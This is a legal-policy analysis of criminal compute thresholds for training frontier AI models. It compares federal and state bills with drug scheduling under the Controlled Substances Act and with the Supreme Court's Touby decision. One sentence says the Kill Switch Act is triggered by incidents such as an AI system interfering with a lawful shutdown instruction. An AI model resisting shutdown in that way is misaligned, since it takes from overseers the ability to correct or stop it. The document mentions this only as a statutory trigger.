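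Under SB 1047, a model had to exceed the $100 million minimum as well as the compute threshold. According to the institute's paper, this protected against covering too many models as compute became cheaper, whereas the earlier draft had protected against covering too few. The dollar figure would also have limited the agency. Even if the agency had cut its threshold to 10^24 operations, a model trained at the median H100 price above would have stayed outside the law until it used about 4.3 × 10^25. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, combined the same two figures and had a separate $5 million test for distilled models. Amendments later brought the law closer to California's.

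### Defying an order and crossing a threshold

Two of the bills in the table include prison terms. Both make it a crime to disobey the government after an official has made a decision about a particular model, but not to train a model above 10^26 operations.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have required a developer to test a covered model and send the results to an Under Secretary of Commerce before releasing it. The Under Secretary would have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary. Only someone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced prison, for up to ten years. Breaking the bill's other rules,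 including the testing requirement, would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could apply earlier, because it covers training and a company's internal use of a model as well as release. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a bill tracker's summary, describes it as authority for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or limit models that pose imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 of the bill as introduced sets out the steps:

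1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. It requires only a preliminary basis, and no court may suspend it before a final order. The developer can ask for a hearing before an officer whom the Secretary designates.
3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
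4. The Secretary must withdraw the order once the risk has passed or the developer meets the conditions stated in it.

Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. A person who had actual notice of the order and willfully violated it, or induced someone else to, could also be fined up to $1 million per violation and imprisoned for up to ten years. That includes people the order does not name, such as an outside contractor who knows about it and restarts a suspended training run.

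When the Agency in the invented statute lowers the threshold, the change applies at once to every developer in the country, including companies the Agency has never heard of. Each one has to find the new rule and work out whether it affects its own plans. An emergency order, by contrast, names the developer and the model, gives the Secretary's reasons, and sets out what must stop and by when. Few people could break such an order by accident, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant actually knew of it.

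The two crimes also give officials different kinds of power. A revised threshold changes the rule for everyone, so the Agency can't single out one company without affecting its competitors. An emergency order leaves the general rule as Congress wrote it, which probably makes it easier to defend as a delegation, but it lets an official stop a particular company while its rivals carry on. The hearing, the written finding and the expiry dates are meant to limit that power. The bar on early court intervention weakens those safeguards, since a provisional order could delay a large project for six weeks before a judge could suspend the order.

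An emergency order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act cannot replace an accurate threshold, because section 8 applies only to developers of frontier models, which the Act defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An order also extends by default to modified versions of the named model and to models trained on it, so it would cover many distilled copies. But if another company independently reached the same capability with 6 × 10^25 operations, the Secretary could not use section 8 against it, however dangerous the model was. Since the Under Secretary has no power to lower the threshold, only Congress could close this gap.

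Orders under the Kill Switch Act would come later and carry no prison term. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after a specified incident, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or causing at least ten deaths. The Secretary could then order a company to shut down the system or cut off its users, but not to stop training. The two bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would let the federal government suspend a frontier developer's work over imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8, unless another law expressly referred to that section.

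### The bills of late 2026

The July bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, has since produced a revised version without Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The ten-year prison term described above comes from the July text.

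The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The invented statute has a similar licensing system, but its crime is training a model without a license. In any licensing law, the definition of an advanced model determines who must apply.

The SAFE AI Act would bring an agency closer to setting compute limits directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs used to develop them. Compute is one of those inputs, so the Center could apparently cap how much a company uses. The outline that preceded the draft included civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,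 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If Congress later added prison terms for exceeding such a limit, the Center would define a crime by setting the limit.

### Pairing a statutory definition with a regulatory one

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* favors combining a general definition in the statute with a more detailed one that an agency issues and updates. Executive Order 14110, though not a statute, had this structure. It described the models of concern by their dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. It then required the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The order's own compute thresholds applied only until the department did so.

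The institute's historical example is American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, so changing the number no longer helped, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

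That experience favors a broad grant of power, such as the executive order's instruction to set "technical conditions", over SB 1047's permission to change two compute figures. An agency with only the narrow power could do nothing about a new kind of system that became dangerous with very little training compute. The institute also sees drawbacks in a broad grant, which would let unelected officials decide which models to regulate and would be more open to challenge under the nondelegation and major questions doctrines. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. For a crime, the narrow version looks safer because a developer can check a planned training run against a number much more easily than against a changing set of technical conditions.

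Even a narrow power may be slow to use. The institute estimates that a rule takes from several months to several years to go from proposal to final version, and usually another 30 to 60 days to take effect. White House review of economically significant rules can add several months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a threshold that was accurate when an agency proposed it would be more than four times too high 18 months later. Congress can set a deadline or shorten the procedure by statute, and an agency can skip steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Skipping the wait for a criminal threshold would give developers less time to learn of the change.

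The institute's most practical advice is to state the agency's power explicitly. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower. The statute told the department to regulate such motors but did not expressly authorize it to define them. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that form of deference, so a court today would decide for itself which reading was better. If a statute, like the early draft of SB 1047, named no agency to calculate the equivalent of 10^26 operations, a developer could challenge any official figure in the same way.

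The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by naming both the official and the number to be changed, though its drafting is careless. The updating clause refers to the threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. The drafters evidently meant paragraph 12, since l is the twelfth letter, and a court would probably read the clause that way. In a criminal statute, though, defense lawyers could argue that a revised threshold had no legal basis.

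## Drug scheduling as a model for updating a crime

None of the federal bills above would let an agency lower a compute threshold and so expose more developers to prison. An agency has had similar power over drugs since 1970 under the Controlled Substances Act. The Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, and makes it a crime to manufacture, distribute or possess a listed drug without authorization. Congress wrote the offenses, the penalties and the original lists. The Attorney General may add drugs, remove them or move them between schedules, and has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department.

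Placing a substance on one of the lists, which is called scheduling, changes one term in a crime that Congress has otherwise defined. A chemist who makes an unlisted stimulant on Monday may be breaking no federal drug law, but if DEA's listing takes effect overnight, making it on Tuesday is a serious felony. Lowering the threshold in the invented statute would put some developers in the same position.

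### Permanent scheduling

The Attorney General can start a scheduling proceeding alone, at the request of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, or on a petition from any interested party. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the Attorney General to find that the substance has a potential for abuse and to make further findings that depend on the schedule. For Schedule I, which carries the most severe penalties, the drug must have a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision. The other schedules cover drugs with an accepted medical use, ranked broadly from most to least dangerous.

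Before making these findings, the Attorney General must consider eight factors:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. the scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. its history and current pattern of abuse
5. the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
6. the risk to public health
7. how likely it is to cause psychological or physical dependence
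8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the lists, meaning a chemical one step away from it

The Act doesn't weight the eight factors, so two officials could consider all of them and disagree about the result, as they could under the guided statute.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a large say in drug scheduling. The Attorney General must ask it for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation, which a specialist unit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes, according to FDA's *Controlled Substance Staff Functional Roles*. Under section 811, the U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, HHS's scientific and medical findings bind the Attorney General, who cannot schedule a drug if HHS recommends against it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026),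 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2024 that the rest of the recommendation binds DEA until DEA opens a formal rulemaking. The office also concluded that DEA owes the recommendation "significant deference" after that.

Interested parties can then demand a hearing. Because the Act requires a decision "on the record", they can call witnesses and cross-examine opposing witnesses before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the agency. Most federal rules, including any issued under the guided statute, need only public notice and comment. Once DEA issues a scheduling rule, anyone it harms can challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

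### Temporary scheduling

Drug makers exploited the time this procedure took. In the early 1980s, DEA typically needed 6 to 12 months to schedule a dangerous new drug, according to the Supreme Court in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Chemists could alter a listed drug slightly, keep its effects, and sell the new version until the government scheduled that too. Congress responded in 1984 by adding section 811(h), which lets the Attorney General put a substance in Schedule I for a limited time if doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety."

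The Attorney General needs to consider only the fourth, fifth and sixth factors, which concern the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. Within those, the emphasis is on actual abuse, diversion from lawful supplies, and secret importation, manufacture or distribution. The Attorney General must still make the three findings for Schedule I. HHS receives notice and can comment, but it cannot block the order, and there is no hearing.

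The DEA used this power in 1987 against 4-methylaminorex, a drug sold as "Euphoria". While the temporary order was in force, agents found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, whose convictions led to the Supreme Court decision upholding the power. The DEA later made the listing permanent.

| | Permanent scheduling | Temporary scheduling in 1991 | Temporary scheduling now |
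|---|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Potential for abuse, plus findings for the schedule | Imminent hazard, plus findings for Schedule I | Same as 1991 |
| Factors | Eight | Three | Three |
| HHS's role | Can block the listing | Can comment | Can comment |
| Public procedure | Published proposal and hearing | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Duration | Until DEA or Congress changes it | 1 year, plus 6 months if a permanent case is open | 2 years, plus 1 year if a permanent case is open |
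| Court challenge | Directly, in a court of appeals | Only as a defense to prosecution | Same as 1991 |

PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §811* gives the current time limits. In 2012, Congress doubled the maximum length of a temporary listing from 18 months to three years. The change gives DEA more time to complete the case for permanent scheduling, but it also lets a temporary listing stand longer without a hearing, HHS's approval or a direct challenge in court.

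### How DEA has used its powers

In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 208 substances that DEA had acted on between 2020 and 2025. The law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and DEA obtained one every time. The other 113 went through routes that require no evaluation, such as temporary scheduling. DEA had published a final decision on 84 of the 95, and all 84 matched HHS's recommendation.

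The perfect match between DEA and HHS is weaker evidence of sound decisions than it appears. DEA cannot schedule a drug over HHS's objection and must defer to HHS on the science, so the law produces much of the agreement. GAO found that neither agency had written down how its staff should evaluate a substance. FDA has never defined "potential for abuse", the phrase on which every listing depends, and its officials told GAO they use "professional judgment". The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that the missing procedures could make future decisions inconsistent. The guided statute would have the same weakness if the Agency never said how it decides whether a smaller model "matches" an older one.

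The permanent procedure has become much slower than it was in the 1980s, at least in difficult cases. FDA took three years to answer DEA's request for an evaluation of xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. In spring 2026, DEA still hadn't finished its review. FDA officials told GAO that drugs like xylazine are hard to assess without a definition of abuse potential, because they don't closely resemble anything on the lists.

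The emergency power can also be slow. In March 2022 DEA asked HHS to evaluate five sedatives related to Valium, including etizolam. The temporary order came 16 months later, in July 2023, although the Act would have allowed one after 30 days' notice. The permanent scheduling proceeding was still open in July 2025, so DEA extended the order for up to another year. At the 8.4-month halving time from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, a compute threshold left unchanged for the 40 months from March 2022 to July 2025 would be about 27 times too high.

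### The class-wide fentanyl order

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid with many possible chemical variants. In February 2018 DEA used section 811(h) to put a whole class of them in Schedule I. The order described ways to modify the fentanyl molecule and covered any resulting substance, including those nobody had yet made. FDA officials told GAO that the class could contain nearly 24 million chemicals, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026).

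DEA could not make the order permanent in the ordinary way, because the Act requires a separate evaluation of each substance. A staff that completed 100 evaluations a day would need more than 650 years to evaluate the whole class. DEA asked HHS to begin in April 2019, and the first results arrived in July 2020. By then the order would have lapsed if Congress had not extended it. Congress kept extending it, eventually to September 30, 2025. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, puts the whole class in Schedule I permanently and sets a minimum of ten years in prison for trafficking 100 grams or more.

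Bureaucracy Times describes the seven-year order as an emergency measure that had effectively become permanent law. That is a fair criticism of the scheduling procedure, which could not handle a class of this size. But the order lasted so long only because members of Congress voted to keep it, and they had to vote because it had an expiry date. An agency's revision of a compute threshold could likewise expire unless Congress renewed it. Congress would then have to take a position on each revision, though it could renew them all with little scrutiny.

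The class-wide order also shows the risk of an agency criminalizing substances it has not examined. In a 2021 GAO report, research organizations warned that some people could be convicted over substances that turn out to have little or no potential for abuse. Congress accepted that risk, and in the same act made it easier for institutions to get permission to study the class. Lawmakers may soon take the same approach to nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. The Congressional Record lists a 2026 bill to schedule them permanently.

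### Marijuana and the slowness of revision

The attempt to move marijuana to a less restrictive schedule has taken more than four years so far. Congress put the drug in Schedule I in 1970. President Biden asked for a review in October 2022, and in August 2023 HHS recommended Schedule III, which is for drugs with an accepted medical use and a lower potential for abuse. Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel then rejected DEA's reading of the statute. The Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024, but the hearing on it stalled for a year.

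In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish rescheduling marijuana as quickly as possible. The agencies had still taken no final action on the 2024 proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025). In April 2026, the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, immediately moved FDA-approved marijuana products and those sold under state medical licenses to Schedule III (Justice Department, 2026). He avoided the usual hearing by using a separate power to carry out a drug treaty. Rescheduling all other marijuana had to wait for a new hearing, which began on June 29.

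DEA chose which outside parties could join the hearing, and all of them were understood to oppose rescheduling marijuana (Law360, *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings*). After GAO published its audit in September, three of them asked for a pause, and Judge Derek Julius agreed on September 29 (Hasse 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). Julius later refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony but allowed briefs about the audit (Angell 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). The parties had filed their last briefs by November 6 and were waiting for a decision (Angell 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

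Two presidents from opposing parties pushed to reschedule marijuana, and the change remains unfinished. Much of the dispute is about how to apply the statutory phrase "currently accepted medical use", which has not changed since 1970. FDA used to apply a five-part test close to its own standard for approving drugs. For the marijuana review, HHS used a new two-part test, based on whether health professionals already use the drug widely under state programs and whether some credible science supports that use. The Drug Report, which opposes rescheduling, argues that marijuana would have failed the older test. Supporters can answer that the Act never required FDA approval, and that the older test didn't account for how doctors in many states already practice. Officials changed the result by changing the test, and an agency measuring algorithmic efficiency could do the same by choosing a different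 baseline or allowing models more inference compute.

Drug law also makes it much easier to add a crime quickly than to remove one. Temporary scheduling can only put substances into Schedule I, and marijuana partly avoided the slow procedure only because a treaty happened to cover it. The guided statute is even more one-sided, since it lets the Agency lower the threshold but not raise it. If the Agency cut the threshold too far because of a mistaken measurement, it might need Congress to undo the mistake.

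### Defining the crime by similarity

Congress has also banned some drugs without listing them. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Analogue Act) covers an unlisted substance whose chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II and whose effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or stronger. Proof that the seller claimed or intended such an effect can replace proof of the effect itself. If the substance is meant for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug. No agency has to act first, so a new drug can be illegal from the day someone invents it. But it can be hard to know whether a drug is covered, because "substantially similar" has no numerical meaning, experts often disagree about it, and one jury's answer about a chemical does not bind the next jury. The early draft of SB 1047 used the same method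 for AI models. A prosecutor would have to prove that two models were similar enough, probably against opposing experts who used different tests.

### How far the comparison with compute holds

Drug scheduling and threshold updates have the same legal structure. They also serve a similar purpose, since both drugs and AI models change faster than statutes. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026) describes officials who struggle to keep up with new street drugs, partly because short-staffed laboratories cannot always adopt new testing methods. The guided statute follows the scheduling model fairly closely, with required findings, listed factors and a public procedure. The open-ended statute has none of the Act's specific findings or factors, so drug law offers little support for it.

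A finding about a drug normally stays true. The molecule in Euphoria has the same effects now as it had in 1987, so DEA could settle its status in one proceeding. A finding that developers need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match what 10^26 once achieved starts to go out of date as soon as the Agency publishes it, so the Agency would have to repeat regularly what DEA usually does once for each drug. The difference is mainly practical, but it limits which procedure Congress can copy. Permanent scheduling is too slow, and temporary scheduling requires an imminent hazard, which an ordinary year's gain in efficiency would rarely create. If the Agency used an emergency power for routine updates, it could lose in court for not making the finding the statute requires.

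The breadth of each decision is the difference most likely to matter in a constitutional challenge. A typical drug order covers one substance, while lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations would affect every developer who trains a model with an amount of compute between those figures, whatever the model is for. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court said that how much guidance Congress must give an agency depends on how much power it delegates. A challenger could use that principle to argue that a power to change compute thresholds needs tighter limits than a power to list drugs one at a time.

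The government would have two good answers. DEA's power extends to any "drug or other substance", so it can reach products Congress never considered, while the Agency can change only one number in one offense. DEA also partly controls the punishment, because the maximum sentence for many drugs depends on the schedule it chooses, while the invented statute fixes the maximum at ten years. The government could also point to the class-wide fentanyl order, in which DEA made a general rule covering millions of unexamined products. But Congress voted repeatedly to keep that rule and finally enacted it, so the order is poor evidence that an agency could make such a rule last without Congress's help.

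Evidence of harm is easier to gather for drugs than for AI models. Doctors, poison centers and laboratories can study people who have taken a drug, and the factors for temporary scheduling are written for drugs that people already abuse. A model's dangerous abilities may be unknown until its developer has trained it. The Agency can partly avoid this problem by testing existing models, as the guided statute requires. If several models trained with about 3 × 10^25 operations can now do what only the largest could do before, the Agency has evidence for a lower threshold. But that evidence comes from other developers' models, and a developer with poor methods might use 6 × 10^25 operations and produce a harmless model. In an ordinary drug case, the government has studied the same substance that the defendant made.

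This gap probably doesn't affect whether the delegation is valid, because that depends mainly on the instructions Congress gave. It matters more when a developer challenges a particular update. A court reviewing a permanent scheduling rule accepts DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and a court reviewing a new threshold would similarly ask whether the Agency's tests justified the number it chose. A few good test results might justify lowering the threshold somewhat but not by a factor of ten. The danger of convicting people over harmless models is also a reason to include a license, as the invented statute does. Drug law similarly allows researchers and manufacturers who register with DEA to work with listed drugs.

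The guided statute also has no equivalent of HHS. In drug law, HHS assesses the science, is separate from the department that prosecutes, and can block a permanent listing. The Constitution does not seem to require this separation, because the Court in *Touby* saw no objection to how Congress divides power within the executive branch. If Congress wrote such a check into the statute, however, a new threshold issued without the scientific body's approval would be invalid.

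A second body would be useful because the choice of tests and baselines can change the threshold so much that an agency wanting a wider licensing system could choose the measurements that justified one. Congress could have a technical institute do the measurements and forbid the licensing agency to set a threshold lower than the institute's results supported. The institute would need its own staff and a deadline, since a three-year wait like the one for xylazine would leave the threshold far out of date.

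## Touby v. United States: what the Court upheld and left open

Drug defendants soon challenged DEA's emergency power, and Daniel and Lyrissa Touby's challenge reached the Supreme Court in 1991. Their case is probably the closest precedent for an agency lowering a criminal compute threshold, because they received prison sentences for making a drug that DEA, not Congress, had put on the list.

### The order and the laboratory

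DEA announced in August 1987 that it intended to list Euphoria. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, DEA compared the drug's effects to those of amphetamine in its notice and warned that high doses could cause convulsions, respiratory failure and death. DEA knew of no commercial manufacturer and no approved medical use. FDA had no objection, nobody else commented, and the order took effect on October 15. A year later DEA extended it by six months, and it made the listing permanent on April 13, 1989, two days before the extension ran out.

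On January 5, 1989, during the extension, police in Wanaque, New Jersey, arrested the Toubys after they bought a television with a counterfeit cashier's check. The next day agents searched the couple's home and found the laboratory in their bedroom, along with papers containing the formula. A jury convicted both of making the drug and conspiring to make it. Daniel received 42 months in prison and Lyrissa 27.

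Judge Ackerman (1989) had refused to dismiss the charges before the trial in *United States v. Touby*. He found that Congress had given the Attorney General a goal, a description of the end product, factors to consider and limits on the power. The court of appeals upheld the convictions two to one in *United States v. Touby*, with Judge Sloviter (1990) writing the opinion. The Supreme Court heard the case in April 1991 and ruled for the government a month later. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for all nine justices.

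### How much guidance Congress had to give

The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle. At oral argument, a justice asked their lawyer, Joel Klein, whether he was attacking the standard Congress had set, and he said he was not (transcript of *Daniel Touby, et ux., Petitioners v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1991). The Court thought the concession wise, since it had already upheld much vaguer standards, such as "excessive profits" for military contracts and the "public interest" for broadcast licenses.

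The Toubys suggested that Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's rule can send people to prison. O'Connor replied that the Court's earlier cases were "not entirely clear" on this and cited decisions supporting each side. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Court had hinted that Congress might not be able to let an agency create new crimes in "uncharted fields." But in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), it had upheld wartime price controls under the usual test, even though violating them was a crime. O'Connor left the question open because she thought the temporary scheduling law would pass even the stricter test.

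Justice O'Connor relied on five constraints: the imminent-hazard finding, the three factors the Attorney General had to consider, the 30 days' public notice, the duty to consider HHS's comments, and the findings required for any Schedule I drug. The Schedule I findings mattered in practice. The Toubys had suggested that the Attorney General could ban something as harmless as aspirin, and the Justice Department answered that he could not, because a drug with an accepted medical use does not qualify for Schedule I.

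O'Connor did not include the time limit in her list, although both lower courts had counted it in the law's favor. She mentioned it when describing the law, but in her legal analysis she used it only to explain how long a defendant might have to wait to bring a direct challenge. An agency's power to change a threshold is therefore not invalid under *Touby* merely because the change is permanent.

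The appeals judges had disagreed about who was defining the crime. Sloviter thought Congress had defined it, and the Attorney General merely identified drugs that fit its description. Judge Hutchinson, who dissented, pointed out that prosecutors had to prove only that the defendant made a drug on the list, not that the drug fit the description. Likewise, for the hypothetical compute crime, the jury would decide whether an unlicensed run exceeded the threshold, not whether the model was dangerous. Hutchinson's account seems more accurate, and O'Connor herself wrote of the Attorney General's "discretion to define criminal conduct." She upheld the law because Congress had limited that discretion.

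In *Touby*, the Court unanimously upheld one statute with several specific constraints, after the defendants had conceded that it met the ordinary test for delegations. The decision does not establish that every criminal delegation is valid. The Court also did not hold that Congress must always include such constraints, so a law without them might still be valid. Judges still disagree about what the decision left open. For example, a dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Pheasant* would require Congress to define at least the criminal act and the penalty.

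A compute law would also lack an advantage the government had in *Touby*. Sloviter had reasoned that even if new crimes in uncharted fields needed a stricter standard, drugs were not such a field, because the Attorney General had been scheduling them since 1970. No agency has comparable experience with criminal limits on AI training.

The other advantage came up when Justice John Paul Stevens asked both lawyers whether making Euphoria was already illegal. Jeffrey Minear, arguing for the government, said it was, because federal law required drug manufacturers to register. The registration offense carried up to a year in jail, so he agreed that the listing mostly increased the penalty. Klein replied that a registered manufacturer could lawfully have made the drug until DEA listed it, and that anyone could have possessed it. O'Connor did not rely on the registration offense, but a challenger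 to a compute law could stress the difference from Touby, since training below the current threshold may be ordinary, lawful business.

### Writing the rule and prosecuting under it

Klein put most of his effort into a different argument, that Congress had given the Attorney General the power both to create a crime and to prosecute people for it. He did not object to permanent scheduling, because HHS could veto a listing, so two departments had to make separate judgments. Without that veto, he argued, the same official could decide what to ban and whom to charge.

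Justice Antonin Scalia answered that the President supervises both departments and could direct both decisions even if Congress gave the scheduling power to HHS. He also noted that in practice the head of DEA had listed the drug and a U.S. Attorney had brought the case. Klein said that a cabinet officer could refuse the President's instruction. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that Andrew Jackson had once removed a cabinet officer who refused an order. Klein conceded that a President could eventually get the result he wanted by replacing the officer, but thought that having to do so was still a significant check.

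The Court rejected Klein's argument for much the same reason Scalia did. The separation of powers concerns the division of authority among Congress, the President and the courts. Since the Attorney General and the Secretary of HHS both report to the President, choosing between them was a policy decision for Congress. On this reasoning, an Agency that both set the compute threshold and investigated violations would raise no separation-of-powers problem.

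Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed but warned that the Due Process Clause may limit how far one official can combine prosecution with other functions. The clause requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty. The Toubys had not made a due process claim, so the decision did not rule one out.

The government also argued that officials could hardly use scheduling to target a particular person, because a listing is a general rule about future conduct. That argument is weaker for a compute threshold. If an agency lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations when only one company was planning a run between those sizes, the change would affect that company almost as directly as an order naming it. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence for the change would make such targeting harder to hide.

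### Challenging the order after an indictment

The 1984 law provided that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review." Klein argued that this made the delegation invalid. Courts require an intelligible principle partly so that they can check whether an official has obeyed Congress, and they cannot do that if they are forbidden to review the order.

Klein argued that even if a defendant could challenge the order at trial, that was too late, because someone who believed DEA had wrongly listed a drug would have to break the law, face prosecution, and risk ten years or more in prison if the challenge failed. He asked the justices to imagine a Transportation Secretary who could declare a car unsafe for 18 months, with no review until a driver was on trial. One justice replied that people often have to break a criminal statute before they can challenge it. Klein answered that businesses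 can normally challenge a regulation before the government enforces it.

The justices pressed the government too. Minear read the clause as blocking only the special procedure for court of appeals review, so a defendant could still attack the order before trial. But he also said that a complete ban on review would have been constitutional in this setting, and a justice asked why the Court should then stretch the statute's words to allow any review. Klein objected that Minear's reading also would not stop people from suing in a district court before they were charged.

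O'Connor accepted the government's reading of the clause barring judicial review. The clause postponed direct challenges for up to 18 months, until DEA had completed the permanent proceeding, but a defendant could still challenge the order in a criminal case. That was enough to let a court check that the Attorney General had followed the statute. The nondelegation doctrine did not also require a chance to sue before enforcement.

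Marshall and Blackmun considered the right to challenge the order during a prosecution essential to the result. Marshall called it "a constitutional necessity when administrative standards are enforced by criminal law." He would read the statute as preserving the right because the delegation would otherwise be unconstitutional. Ackerman had taken nearly the opposite view in the trial court, holding that defendants could raise constitutional objections but had no constitutional right to have a court review whether the order complied with the statute. The full Court said only that the opportunity to challenge the order was sufficient, and did not decide whether Congress could abolish that right.

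In such a challenge, Minear said, the defendant would ask the judge to dismiss the indictment and could offer evidence. The government would rely on the record DEA had compiled, and the judge would decide whether the listing was "arbitrary and capricious", a deferential standard under which the listing would stand if the agency had a reasonable basis for it. One justice worried about long hearings before drug trials, but Minear expected the government to win them easily. The Toubys never tried this defense, so the Court did not examine the evidence against Euphoria.

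In a compute case, the hearing could be much longer than Minear expected for drugs, since the experts might disagree about baselines, tests and the compute used by other developers. A right to challenge the threshold only after an indictment would also be of little use to a developer. Few companies would spend tens of millions of dollars on a run that might turn out to be a felony, so most would obey a threshold they thought unlawful. None of the three invented statutes bars a lawsuit before an indictment, which makes them easier to defend on this point than the law in *Touby*.

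### Passing the power to DEA

Congress had given the scheduling power to the Attorney General, but the DEA Administrator signed the order. The Toubys argued that Congress had not authorized this transfer. The Court disagreed, because the Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General delegate "any of his functions" to any officer or employee of the Justice Department and makes no exception for temporary scheduling.

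The Attorney General had transferred his scheduling powers to DEA in 1973, 11 years before Congress created the emergency power. Sloviter recounts that in earlier cases, several courts held that the 1973 regulation did not cover the new power and that DEA had therefore acted without authority. The Attorney General issued a broader regulation in July 1987, about six weeks before DEA's notice on Euphoria. Without it, the Toubys might have had a good defense on nonconstitutional grounds.

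At oral argument, a justice asked how far down the scheduling power could be delegated, and whether a secretary or research assistant could schedule a drug. Minear thought the Constitution required an officer of the United States, a category that includes the head of the DEA but not every employee. A compute statute could avoid the dispute by naming the official who must sign a new threshold and specifying whether a deputy may sign instead.

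### The constraints as a checklist

The table compares the hypothetical statutes with the features the Court relied on in *Touby*. The first five rows list the constraints Justice O'Connor identified on the Attorney General's discretion, and the last row gives her answer on judicial review. A compute law with all six features would be in a strong position, though the Court never said a valid law needs them all.

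| Feature in *Touby* | Open-ended statute | Guided statute | Indexed statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of an imminent hazard | Change is necessary to protect the public | Smaller models match the old capability and pose a serious risk of mass casualties or comparable harm | None; the formula applies every year |
| Factors to consider | None | Efficiency gains, test results and the burden on research | None; the Agency measures one quantity |
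| Criteria for what the ban may cover | None | Capability of 10^26-operation models at enactment | A formula and a floor of 10^24 |
| Public notice | Ordinary rulemaking procedure | Notice and comment | Publication before the year begins |
| Comments from another department | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Challenge during a prosecution | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The open-ended statute lacks the kind of limit that the aspirin example illustrates. If the Agency lowered the threshold to 10^21 operations, which would cover many harmless university projects, no specific criterion in that statute would rule this out. Under the guided statute, the Agency would have to show that models trained with 10^21 operations matched those trained with 10^26 at enactment and posed a serious risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The indexed statute would forbid the change because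 it allows no threshold below 10^24.

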